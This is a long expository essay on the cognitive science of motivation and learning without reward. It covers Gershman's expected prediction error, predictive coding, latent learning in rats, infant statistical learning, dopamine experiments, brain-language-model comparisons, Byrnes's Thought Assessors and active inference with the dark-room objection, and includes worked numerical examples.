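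A person who could choose any goal, and cared only about reaching it, would do best to pick something trivial, such as staying in her chair. Gershman therefore looks for a rule for choosing goals that gives less weight to each goal as the person masters it. He calls this a subjective function, because the weights depend on the person's own state, including what she has already learned.

His main example is expected prediction error. It takes the formula for value and replaces each reward with a reward prediction error:

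U = E[ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ]

As in temporal-difference learning, each δ adds an estimate for the next situation. The following δ subtracts that estimate again, so the estimates all cancel except the first. The rewards add up to the value V, which leaves:

U = V − V̂

V is the average value she would actually get from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is her current estimate of it. The estimate must stay roughly fixed while the errors are added up for the terms to cancel. Gershman also allows a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, in which α sets how much value itself counts.

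Suppose a pianist is choosing what to work on, and α is 0.25.

| Goal | V | V̂ | Expected prediction error | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scale she knows well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.23 |
| A prelude she underestimates | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| A concerto far beyond her | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

She chooses the prelude. Once her estimate for it has risen to 0.6, the mixture gives it only 0.15, and she prefers to play the scale until she finds another piece that might go better than she expects. She can't cheat by deciding that everything counts as a success, because V and V̂ would rise together and their difference would be zero. Random noise on a television doesn't attract her either, because it is surprising but never better than expected.

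Unlike the formulas that reward novelty or the size of an error, this one can be negative, so Gershman can use it to explain why people avoid some information. Someone who is too optimistic about her health can expect a test to bring bad news, so U is below zero. Someone who is too pessimistic can expect good news and should want the test. He suggests that the pigeons underestimated the food because it came long after the light, which fits the finding that they prefer the informative option most strongly when that delay is long. The explanation is too flexible unless researchers measure optimism separately, because some level of optimism would fit either choice.

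Other evidence suggests that improvement matters to people. They tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. In a gambling task, how happy people felt at each moment depended strongly on how much better or worse recent outcomes had been than they expected. In another experiment, children could take pencils from a wall, some within easy reach and some high up. When asked to fetch one, most took an easy one, but when invited to make a game of it, they tended to jump for the high ones. Gershman thinks the children playing the game chose a goal that would teach them something about their own abilities.

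These findings fit the theory, but they come from research done for other reasons, and learning progress would explain several of them too. The rule is also hard to use. If the pianist knew that the prelude was worth 0.6, she would no longer estimate it at 0.2. To choose it for its expected prediction error, she needs a second forecast that is better than the first. She might get one from experience, if pieces of that kind have usually gone better than she feared. Gershman accepts that the rule requires people to anticipate which goals will surprise them, but he has not yet worked out a practical way to do so.

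### What selects the goals

If a goal creates a reward, people can't adopt the goal for that reward, because it doesn't exist until they have the goal. Some earlier value has to guide the choice, and that value also needs explaining. Molinaro and Collins treat picking a goal as a choice like any other. A student may want to become a doctor because doctors earn well, because her mother is one, or because she is making progress in learning about the body. Molinaro and Collins concede that their theory is circular, since the value of a goal depends on rewards, which themselves depend on goals.

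The circularity between goals and rewards is less of a problem if it unfolds over time. Rewards from last year's goals can shape this year's goals, and Molinaro and Collins suggest that lasting interests, habits and addictions may develop this way. But the process still has to start somewhere, and copying other people does not explain where they got their goals. Bodily needs and curiosity are better starting points, because an infant does not have to decide to be hungry or to find new things interesting.

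Gershman ends the regress with a rule that people follow without having chosen it. This is reasonable, since evolution could have supplied such a rule, but there may be more than one. According to O'Reilly's *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, different brain circuits contribute to forming goals by handling important outcomes, plans of action and overall worth. People may adopt goals because of salary, imitation or progress without following any single rule to choose between them.

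People also keep goals that they would drop if they followed such a rule. In one experiment that Molinaro and Collins describe, people planned a route to one of two equally distant targets, and a disruption then moved them closer to the other one. They typically carried on towards the first. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that such persistence saves mental effort, protects a goal from distractions and keeps people going when there is no immediate reward. A rule that counted those benefits might favour staying with the first target. However, researchers would have to measure the benefits independently, because otherwise they could use them to justify any amount of stubbornness.

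People can still be maximising when their reward changes. Gershman points out that theorists can always describe someone who picks her own goals as maximising one fixed reward, by counting her goals and expectations as part of her situation. The crossword solver's fixed reward would be reaching whatever goal she currently has. This is maximisation of something more general, but theorists can predict nothing from it until they add a rule for which goal she will choose next. Expected prediction error is one such rule, and Gershman leaves it to future experiments to test whether it predicts the goals people choose.

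Choices that change the person who makes them are the hardest cases for any such rule. Gershman gives the example of deciding to have a baby, which can radically alter what someone finds rewarding. To call this maximisation, a theory would have to specify whether the decision should serve the person's current rewards or the ones they will have as a parent.

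## What people learn by prediction without reward

After a year in a flat above a bakery, a woman knows that the shutters go up at five and that the flour van comes soon afterwards. Nobody rewarded her for learning this, and she did not want to be woken by the noise. If her brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, it can compare each prediction with what happens and improve without a teacher or a reward.

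A wrong forecast produces a sensory prediction error. Diederen and Fletcher point out that, unlike a reward prediction error, it does not indicate whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. A van that comes an hour early produces an error whether the person waiting was looking forward to it or dreading it.

### Predictive coding

The best-known theory of how the brain might learn this way is predictive coding. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 version, the brain processes its input in several levels. Each level sends the one below it a prediction of that lower level's activity. The lower level sends back the error, and the higher level revises its estimate until the error is small.

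Suppose the woman hears footsteps on the stairs and her brain estimates how many people are coming:

prediction = w × h

error = x − prediction

h(new) = h(old) + k × w × error

Here x is the loudness she hears, h is the estimated number of people, and w is how much loudness each person adds. The step size, k, sets how far each error moves the estimate. If she starts by assuming one person, w is 2, k is 0.1 and the actual loudness is 6, the exchange between the two levels goes like this:

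| Round | Estimated number of people | Predicted loudness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.86 |

The estimate approaches 3, where the error disappears. On this theory, that process is perception, and it takes a fraction of a second.

Learning is slower and changes w. If she opens the door and sees only two people, she can't explain the noise by adding a third. Two people should produce a loudness of 4, so an error of 2 remains, and the brain corrects its assumption about how loud people are on these stairs:

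w(new) = w(old) + α × h × error

With a learning rate α of 0.05, w rises from 2 to 2.2. The next time two people come up, she will expect a loudness of 4.4.

Rao and Ballard trained a network to predict photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units learned to respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, although the training didn't reward this. The network predicted only the current image, so forecasting later ones requires an extension of the model. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain has separate cells for predictions and errors. But the model shows that a system can discover useful features of the world just by reducing its own prediction errors.

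### Mazes without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. *Tell me why* recounts that one group found food at the end from the first day and became steadily faster. The second group never found food and improved little. The third group found no food until the eleventh day, then caught up with the first group and went on to reach the food even faster.

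A simple temporal-difference learner could not do this. Without food, every reward and prediction error is 0, so after ten days all its values are still 0 and it is no better prepared than an untrained learner. The rats had apparently learned which turns led where and used that knowledge once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The ten days were not completely free of reward, because getting out of the maze was a small reward. The rats may also have become less afraid of the maze. According to *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, the way rats first experience a maze greatly affects how they later learn about rewards in it. But latent learning appeared in mazes of different designs, including ones with doors that stopped the rats from turning back.

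Tolman went further and proposed that rats have a "cognitive map" that lets them work out new shortcuts. In his sunburst maze, 56 rats learned a winding route to food, and he then blocked the route to see whether they would choose a new path straight towards the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, finds poor replication and little evidence of shortcuts. In the original experiment, the only light came from a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have headed for the lamp without any map. Rats may therefore learn what follows what without being able to picture the whole layout.

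### Infants and syllables

Spoken words usually run together without pauses, so an infant has to find out where each one ends. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996) that infants can do this after two minutes of listening.

The infants heard a monotonous stream of four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku", in random order. *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* explains that the only clue to the word boundaries was how well one syllable predicted the next. "Da" always followed "bi", so its probability after "bi" was 1. Any of the other three words could follow "ku", so the probability of each possible next syllable dropped to 1/3. An infant who tracks these probabilities can treat each drop as the end of a word.

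*Structured Sequence Learning* reports that the infants then looked longer when they heard sequences that crossed a word boundary, such as "kupado", than when they heard the invented words, presumably because the words were now familiar. But the words had also occurred more often than these sequences. In a later experiment, Aslin and colleagues made some words twice as common as others, so that a sequence crossing the boundary between two common words occurred as often as a rare word. The infants could still tell the two apart.

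Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, emphasises that the infants received no instruction, reinforcement or feedback. Interest in speech may keep infants listening, as a defender of reward could argue, but interest in the whole stream doesn't explain how an infant finds out that "ku" ends a word. A more serious doubt is whether the infants predict each syllable at all. They might instead store groups of syllables that tend to stay together, which would also make the invented words familiar.

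Aslin and Saffran (2025) note that children learn the sound categories of their native language by 12 months just by listening, but that parents' responses to an infant's babbling can also shape the sounds the infant makes.

### Two kinds of error in the human brain

Gläscher, Daw and colleagues looked for learning like that of Tolman's rats in 18 people (*States versus Rewards*, 2010). On each trial, a person in a brain scanner saw an abstract image and pressed one of two keys, which led to one of two further images. A second key press led to one of three final images. Each key at the first step led to one middle image 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent.

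For the first 80 trials, the researchers told people which keys to press and paid them nothing. Reward prediction errors were therefore zero throughout, but people could still learn which image tended to follow which key. The researchers measured this learning with an error of its own:

state prediction error = 1 − T

T is the probability the person had given to the image that then appeared. If she had given one image a probability of 0.7, the error is 0.3 when that image appears and 0.7 when the other does. After each trial, her probability for the image that appeared rises by a fraction of the error, and her probability for the other image falls.

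The researchers then told people that the final images were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and let them choose freely. On the first free choice, before anyone had earned money through the full sequence, 13 of the 18 picked the better key. This alone is weak evidence, since guessing would produce a result at least that good about 5 per cent of the time. The stronger evidence is that the model explained people's later choices better when it learned from the unpaid trials in the order each person had seen them than when it learned from 99.6 per cent of shuffled orders.

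Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the top and back of the brain) rose with the state prediction error, while activity in the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error. So the human brain seems to produce both kinds of error, partly in different places.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* notes that once people were earning money, they quickly came to rely less on what they had learned in the unpaid trials. Gläscher and colleagues modelled this as a shift towards stored reward values. But their model included neither working memory nor habit, and Collins's later results suggest that behaviour driven by these can look very much like behaviour driven by stored values.

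### Dopamine and events without value

The scans showed no sign of state prediction errors in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the dopamine that carries reward prediction errors. Direct measurements of dopamine in rats give different results.

Costa and colleagues played rats pairs of neutral sounds, with A always followed by B, and C always followed by D. Later, B came with food and D did not. In the final test, normal rats looked for food more after A than after C, although A had never come with food. They must have linked A with B before B was paired with food. Researchers call this procedure sensory preconditioning.

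While the rats heard the neutral pairs, dopamine in the striatum rose at every cue. The response faded as the cues became familiar, but faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which came without warning. When the researchers reversed the order for another group of rats, the response to B and D returned immediately.

These results alone could fit the reward account if every new sound is slightly rewarding, because B would then be a small reward that A predicted. The researchers tested a third group by swapping the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D were equally familiar and neither had ever been followed by food, so rats that predicted only how much reward was coming should have noticed no difference. The dopamine response came back, which suggests that the rats had predicted a particular cue.

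Other experiments indicate that dopamine helps to form such links. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, found that rats learned neutral pairs less well after a drug that blocked one of two types of dopamine receptor. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* relied on the fact that, in sensory preconditioning, rats respond less to the first cue in the final test if they have heard the neutral pair 48 times instead of the usual 12. Adding many artificial dopamine bursts also made rats respond less, which supports the idea that the bursts strengthened the link between the cues, as extra pairings would. If the bursts had given the cue value, the rats should have responded more.

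Dudhabhate and Costa regard learning without reinforcement as one of the strongest challenges to the view that dopamine signals only errors about value. The human scans measure blood oxygen over seconds and can't isolate dopamine, so they don't refute the rat experiments, but they leave open how far the rat results apply to people.

### Forecasting the next word

Language is a good test of prediction in adults, because researchers can measure how predictable each word is. In 1980, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard found that a word that makes no sense in its sentence, such as "socks" in a sentence about spreading something on bread, produces a distinctive electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds later. The response is generally larger for less predictable words. However, unexpected words are also harder to fit into the sentence, so the response might reflect that difficulty rather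 than a failed prediction.

To test whether readers predict specific words, Katherine DeLong and colleagues looked at the word before the surprising one. In one sentence, a boy goes out on a windy day to fly "a kite" or, less predictably, "an airplane". "A" and "an" mean the same thing, so "an" should surprise only a reader who already expects "kite". In 2005, they reported that "an" did surprise readers. Nine laboratories later repeated the experiment with 334 people. Their study, published in 2018, confirmed the effect of the unexpected noun but found no convincing effect of "a" or "an". People may predict the general meaning of upcoming words more often than the exact words.

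More recent studies compare brain recordings with language models, computer programs trained to predict the next word of a text. A model represents each word in its context as a long list of numbers. Researchers use part of a story to find a formula that predicts brain activity from those numbers, then test the formula on the rest. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models and found that the ones that predicted the next word better also tended to match brain activity better. The next year, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a half-hour podcast. Brain activity contained information about a word hundreds of milliseconds before the speaker said it, and the response after the word was larger when the model had given the word a lower probability.

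A model and a brain may match because both represent the same features of language, so these results may be weaker support for prediction than they appear. A person has to register a sentence's grammar, topic and meaning to understand it, and a program has to register them to predict words well. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that skill at predicting the next word did not best explain which representations matched the brain. Within a single language model, the representations that were best at predicting future words matched the brain less well than others did.

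The early brain activity may also have a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words are related, so a response to "salt and" already carries some information about "pepper", even if the listener predicts nothing. In 2025, Inés Schönmann and colleagues showed that the same apparent anticipation is also present in the sound of the speech itself, which cannot predict anything. Better tests would compare moments when the earlier words are equally informative but people's expectations differ.

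### Alexander's argument about levels

Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the process that trains a mind need not appear in its thoughts. So even if prediction trains much of the brain, people need not aim to predict.

One of Alexander's examples is a child learning arithmetic. When a teacher says "three plus three is", a child who knows how to add can predict the next word. Memorising the answer would work for that sum, but knowing how to add also works for sums she has never heard. Her errors in predicting the teacher could therefore help her learn to add. Alexander calls the example an oversimplification, and it leaves out the teacher's praise, which may also have taught her.

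He makes the same point about evolution with the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy. Natural selection shaped the monk's brain for reproduction, but the monk uses it to decide against reproducing. People also don't notice the machinery that learning builds. Some of the brain cells that track a person's location seem to work together in patterns that mathematicians would describe as doughnut-shaped, but people find their way without being aware of these patterns.

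The argument is convincing against anyone who infers that a brain trained by prediction must want accurate predictions. As with the earlier distinction between reward as a teaching signal and reward as a target, the signal that corrects a learner can differ from what the learner wants. But the argument does not establish how much of the brain is trained by prediction. For that, Alexander relies on the growing popularity of predictive coding among neuroscientists, and the evidence from language is less settled than his essay suggests.

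### Preferences that prediction does not supply

The argument also leaves open where a person's aims come from. Suppose the woman above the bakery comes home hungry and lonely, expecting soup in her kitchen and a friend at home next door. She would learn from an empty pot that she was wrong about the soup. But if she is right about both, she still has to choose between eating and company, and her neighbour could know the same facts and choose differently.

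The rats in the salt experiment show the same problem, since their behaviour towards the lever reversed although they still expected the same salt. Something other than the accuracy of their prediction must have caused the change, although defenders of active inference would call it a further kind of prediction.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that the brain has two systems, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It generates the signals that make food, warmth, play or company rewarding, and it has its own simple sensory areas, such as a visual area that quickly detects faces and threats.

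People care about things that no innate circuit could recognise. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, but evolution can't have built in a detector for admired colleagues. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for crying or for goosebumps. Each one begins with inputs from many cells in the learning subsystem, keeps the connections that improve its prediction and weakens the rest, so that eventually a learned idea can set off an innate reaction.

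Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. A baby laughs when she is tickled or plays peekaboo, which he explains as an innate response to slight danger in a safe setting. An assessor that learns to predict this response can later respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as an awkward remark at dinner. In this theory, prediction connects ideas to feelings, but the innate signal determines which feeling the assessor learns to predict.

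The article says the details of the theory are far from validated. The supporting evidence includes a 2023 finding that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specialised instructions there. Researchers have also identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. These findings support the idea of innate social drives, but many theories include such drives. Evidence for Thought Assessors in particular would have to show that circuits learn to predict separate innate reactions and then let new ideas trigger those reactions.

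### Whether imitation needs reward

Children learn a lot by copying other people, but it is unclear whether they would do so without reward. Byrnes believes people imitate because they want to, even if they are unaware of it. A boy may copy his sister because she has shown him where the biscuits are, or he may take up her hobby because he admires her. In the second case, Byrnes thinks an innate social drive makes the hobby itself attractive.

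Others, including the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, give a larger role to what children absorb from the culture around them. Heyes explains much imitation by ordinary association. Someone who has often seen a hand open while opening her own will tend to open hers when she sees another person do so. In laboratory tests, people make a movement more slowly while watching someone make a different one, even when copying would only hinder them. A desire to imitate does not obviously explain this.

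Distinguishing between learning an action and performing it resolves part of the disagreement. In a 1965 experiment by Albert Bandura, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished afterwards copied fewer of the attacks than children who saw the adult rewarded or saw no consequences. But when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. Like Tolman's rats, the children had learned more than they first showed, and the prospect of reward affected how much of it they performed.

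Songbirds use both kinds of learning. According to Asterisk, a young bird first memorises an older bird's song by listening, and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine cells respond when a note is closer to the remembered song, or further from it, than before. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Byrnes can count this as reward, since the signal depends on how good each attempt is and helps the bird sing better. Someone who favours prediction could equally say that the memory is the forecast and the bird is correcting its errors. To find out whether human imitation depends on a similar signal, researchers would need to weaken that signal and see whether people stopped copying actions they still remembered.

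## Whether wanting is a kind of predicting

A hungry, lonely person can't decide whether to eat or look for company from an accurate forecast alone. Defenders of active inference answer that she also makes predictions about herself. She expects to be fed, so hunger is a prediction error, and she can correct it by eating. On this view, wanting something is a way of predicting it, so people don't need separate rewards or desires.

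The theory comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues at University College London. *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* uses body temperature to explain the intuition. A person can survive only at a body temperature of around 37°C, so a reading of 37°C is better evidence that she will survive than a reading of −5°C. She therefore acts to get the readings that a living person would expect.

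### Value as evidence

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, express this idea in a formula:

value of s = ln P(s | m)

Here s is what the person senses, m is her model of herself and the world, and P(s | m) is the probability the model gives to that sensation. Statisticians call this probability the evidence for the model, so value, which is its natural logarithm (ln), is the "log evidence". Her surprise is this value with the sign reversed, and in this theory it means how improbable a sensation is, not how startled she feels. If her model gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1, warmth has a value of −0.105 and cold a value of −2.303. The highest possible value is 0, for something she was certain would happen.

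Friston and his co-authors think this avoids circular reasoning in theories of reward. In those theories, the best behaviour maximises value, but value is defined as whatever the best behaviour maximises. They add that it would be hard to write a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper.

A brain could not easily calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. The theory therefore has it minimise a related quantity:

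free energy = surprise + error in beliefs about the causes

The second term measures how far her beliefs are from the best ones she could hold on the evidence. It can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Suppose she feels a draught and wrongly blames the heating. When she notices the open window, her beliefs improve and the second term falls. She then shuts the window, the room warms up, and the first term, surprise, falls too. Perception and action thus both reduce free energy.

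The theory also offers an explanation of how an expectation can move an arm. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, compare action to a reflex that removes the difference between what the brain predicts it will sense and what it senses. On this account, a person picks up a cup by predicting the feeling of their hand around it, and their muscles contract until they feel it.

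In the 2012 paper, the researchers tried the idea on a standard engineering puzzle. A car has to park partway up the side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. They gave a simulated driver no reward for parking, only a firm belief that after 16 steps it would be standing still at the parking place. The program worked out which movements would make that belief true, and the car rolled away from the target before returning to it. The simulation shows that a belief about the future can serve as a goal, but the researchers chose the belief, just as other engineers would have chosen the reward.

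### Risk and ambiguity

To plan ahead, a person has to compare sensations she hasn't had yet. Active inference scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and the best plan has the lowest score:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ Q(o | π) × ln [ Q(o | π) ÷ P(o) ]

ambiguity = the average, over the states s she expects, of −Σ P(o | s) × ln P(o | s)

The plan is π (pi), and o is an outcome, something she might observe. Q(o | π) is the probability she forecasts for that outcome if she follows the plan. P(o) is its preferred probability, which takes the place of a reward. Σ means adding up over all possible outcomes. Risk therefore measures how far her forecast is from her preferences, and it is zero when the two match exactly.

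Ambiguity concerns how much she can learn from her observations. The state s is the true condition of the world, which she may not be able to see, and P(o | s) is the probability of each observation in that state. A reliable thermometer always reads "cold" in a cold room, so its ambiguity is 0. A broken one that reads "warm" or "cold" at random has an ambiguity of 0.69 whatever the temperature. Friston and his co-authors give the example of a noisy discotheque, where it is hard to tell what is going on from what one hears.

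The same score can be rearranged as:

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

The expected log preference is the average of ln P(o) under her forecast, and it works like an expected reward. The information gain is how much she expects to learn about the state of the world. This gives her a reason to look at a map before setting off, even if she has no preference for seeing one. When she is already certain about the world, she has nothing to learn and chooses between plans by her preferences alone.

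### A choice between two rooms

An example shows where this differs from maximising reward. Suppose a woman's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for being warm and 0.1 for being cold. She can spend the night in room A, where the heating works with a probability of 0.8, or in room B, which is certain to be warm. She can always feel whether she is warm or cold, so ambiguity is zero for both rooms.

For someone who treats the log of each preferred probability as a reward, the expected reward is:

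A: 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.545

B: 1 × ln 0.9 = −0.105

She takes room B. For someone who minimises expected free energy, the score is the risk:

A: 0.8 × ln (0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln (0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.044

B: 1 × ln (1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.105

She takes room A, although it may leave her cold and room B can't.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of warmth | 0.8 | 1 |
| Expected log preference (higher is better) | −0.545 | −0.105 |
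| Spread of outcomes | 0.500 | 0 |
| Risk (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.105 |

She prefers room A because she is trying to match a distribution. Her preferences give cold a 10 per cent chance, so her ideal room would be cold 10 per cent of the time. Room A has a 20 per cent chance of cold and room B has none, and by this measure room A is closer. She would even choose a room with a 75 per cent chance of warmth over room B, though not one with a 70 per cent chance.

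The table's third row gives the same explanation in terms of information. The spread of outcomes, which information theorists call entropy, is 0 when the result is certain and grows as it becomes harder to guess. Subtracting it from the lost reward gives the risk, so room A's unpredictability lowers its risk. The rearranged formula counts this reduction as information gain, because in room A she will find out something she didn't know. But she only finds out whether the heating works, which she didn't need to know until she chose that room.

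A defender could say that 0.9 and 0.1 are the wrong numbers for someone who hates the cold. If her preferred probability of warmth is 0.99, room A's risk is 0.43 and room B's is 0.01, so she takes room B. But she would still prefer a 98 per cent chance of warmth to a certainty. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved that the conflict with reward disappears when all the preferred probability is on the outcomes that bring the most reward, which here means 1 for warmth and 0 for cold.

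Even then, the standard version of active inference is sure to find the best action only when it plans one step ahead. It compares fixed sequences of actions, such as walking to the bakery and then buying bread, but the best plan may depend on what happens on the way. If the bakery is shut, for example, the best plan may be to go to the supermarket. Da Costa and his co-authors show that a newer version, which plans what to do in each situation that could arise, can maximise reward over any finite number of steps.

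Active inference also allows for inconsistent choices. In the 2017 paper, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to e^(−γG), where the precision, γ, measures the person's confidence in her plans. (Reward theories use the same letter for the discount factor, which is a different quantity.) With a precision of 1, she would choose room A only 52 per cent of the time, because the two scores are so close. With a precision of 50, she would choose it 95 per cent of the time. Friston and his co-authors suggest that dopamine signals precision. In their account, a dopamine burst after a promising cue means she has become more confident about what to do.

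### The snack lotteries

Few experiments have tested whether people choose in this way. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015), 20 hungry students in Salzburg chose between lotteries for snacks. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely to be the prize. The students made 100 choices in each of three sessions, knowing that the researchers would play out one of their chosen lotteries at the end.

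The researchers had asked the students to rate 18 snacks and used only the six with middling ratings, so that nobody was playing for a favourite. In half the choices, the two lotteries were about equally attractive on average but contained different numbers of snacks. Someone who maximised expected utility would be roughly indifferent between them, while someone who minimised risk in the active-inference sense would prefer the lottery with more snacks, because its outcomes are more spread out. The spread is 0 for a single snack and 1.39 for four.

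Sixteen of the 20 students tended to prefer the more varied lotteries. Students chose as active inference predicted in 75 per cent of the cases where it predicted a clear preference and utility theory predicted a weak one, none, or the opposite. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours and then saw one of the colours on a screen. They also preferred the larger sets, although nothing they valued depended on the result.

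This is evidence that people like variety, but much weaker evidence that they minimise free energy. The researchers say the students were keeping their options open, but a student who picked four snacks could not choose among them later, because the outcome was random. Some may just have liked seeing more things on offer. The researchers accept that a utility theorist could add a bonus for variety, but reply that active inference requires the preference, whereas utility theory would have to add it afterwards.

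The comparison of models also depended on how the researchers fitted precision. Active inference described the choices of 15 students better than expected utility did when each student's precision was fitted separately, but the two models' total scores were almost equal when everyone was given the same precision. Because the snacks were all about equally good, the experiment provides little evidence about a case like the two rooms, where variety means a real chance of something bad. A stronger test would let people choose between a favourite snack for certain and a lottery that included a disliked one, and measure how much they would give up for variety.

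### Turning preferences into rewards

Preferred probabilities and rewards are easy to convert into each other. The reward for an outcome is the log of its preferred probability:

U(o) = ln P(o)

To go back, one raises e to the power of each reward and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(o) = e^U(o) ÷ Σ e^U(o)

If warmth has a reward of 0 and cold a reward of −2.197, their exponentials are 1 and 0.111, and dividing each by their sum gives preferred probabilities of 0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for cold. Adding 5 to both rewards would not change these probabilities. The same calculation can turn any finite list of outcomes with rewards into a list of preferred probabilities, so someone who sees a woman go to the fire every evening can equally well say that warmth rewards her or that she expects to be warm.

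Friston and his co-authors acknowledge this in their 2012 paper. They cite the complete class theorem, a result from statistics by which any reasonable way of making decisions is the best one for at least one combination of beliefs and costs. The same choices can come from different beliefs paired with different costs. Friston and his co-authors treat the costs as part of the beliefs, but a reward theorist could keep the two separate, and the choices alone would not favour either account.

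#### What is left to explain

The theory's advantage might be that it explains where preferences come from. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* repeats the criticism that value functions describe preferences without explaining their origin. Friston and his co-authors propose a hierarchy in which evolution shapes a person's broadest expectations and learning adjusts the rest. This is plausible, but if evolution can make people expect warmth, it can also make warmth rewarding. Singh and colleagues gave much the same account of rewards when they searched for the reward functions that best served a creature's fitness.

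The 2012 paper makes a more technical argument that expectations can describe things rewards can't. If value is like height on a hillside and a person always climbs, she can never return to where she started. Walking and handwriting repeat in cycles, so no such hillside can describe them, but a person can expect to move in a cycle. This argument applies to a person who only climbs, not to reinforcement learning in general, because a learner rewarded for every stride can repeat the same cycle for as long as the rewards last.

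Expected free energy also has two parts that ordinary reward lacks, the credit for variety and the value of information. *Decision, Inference, and Information* treats the value of reducing uncertainty as separate from any preference for particular outcomes. Experiments can test the predictions that follow from these parts, as the snack lotteries did. The two parts add to reward instead of replacing it, and *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes surprise minimisation as an extension of utility maximisation. Adding a curiosity bonus to a reward theory gives some of the same results, but active inference also fixes how much information counts relative to preference, since both are logarithms of probabilities. I think that is its most distinctive claim about choice, and the snack experiment tested only part of it.

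### The dark room

A well-known objection to the theory that people act to avoid surprise is that they could do so by shutting themselves in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected would happen. They don't, so they must want something else. Lundh (2026) reports in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook on the theory, that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated this objection.

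Friston's side replies that surprise depends on the model. A dark room is easy to predict once a person is in it, but she does not expect to spend her life there. If her model gives daytime darkness a probability of 0.05, each dark day has a surprise of 3.0, even if nothing changes in the room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might expect to spend long periods in such a place. Lundh, who thinks the objection fails, quotes Friston and colleagues on animals that live in dark caves.

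Another reply is that people are curious. Someone who enters a dark room doesn't know what is in it, so she first turns on the light. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, similarly argue that minimising the difference between likely and desired outcomes leads people to visit various states as well as the best one.

The light switch explains why she looks around, but not why she leaves. Once she has seen four bare walls and is sure nothing will change, she has nothing more to learn from the room. She might still be curious about what is outside, but if she already knew that too, then on the theory's own formula only her preferences could make her leave. So the reply that appeals to curiosity eventually depends on the claim that she expects not to be in the room.

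After a month in the dark room, a good forecaster would predict darkness for the next morning. If the woman's expectation of light followed the evidence, it would fade, and she would settle down. For her to keep trying the door, the expectation must stay the same even though it is wrong every day. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* acknowledges that the theory needs a model biased towards favourable observations, which is not necessarily the most accurate one. The dark room therefore refutes the simpler idea that a brain could get all its motives from trying to predict well, but it doesn't refute active inference.

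### Predictions in place of desires

The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the dark room is a problem about motivation, and that theories of the predictive brain have not solved it. In his view, the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or would need more computation than a real brain can manage. He thought Friston's general principle might avoid the problem, but only as an idealisation that is not literally true of any animal.

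Andy Clark, a philosopher who helped popularise the idea of the predictive brain, is more hopeful. He accepts that people have desires, and thinks a desire can be a kind of prediction that leads a person to make it come true. Reaching for a cup fits his view well. If the prediction of a hand around the cup drives the arm, the brain needs no separate command to move. But this explains how someone reaches for a cup she wants, while Klein asks why she wants that cup and not the biscuit beside it.

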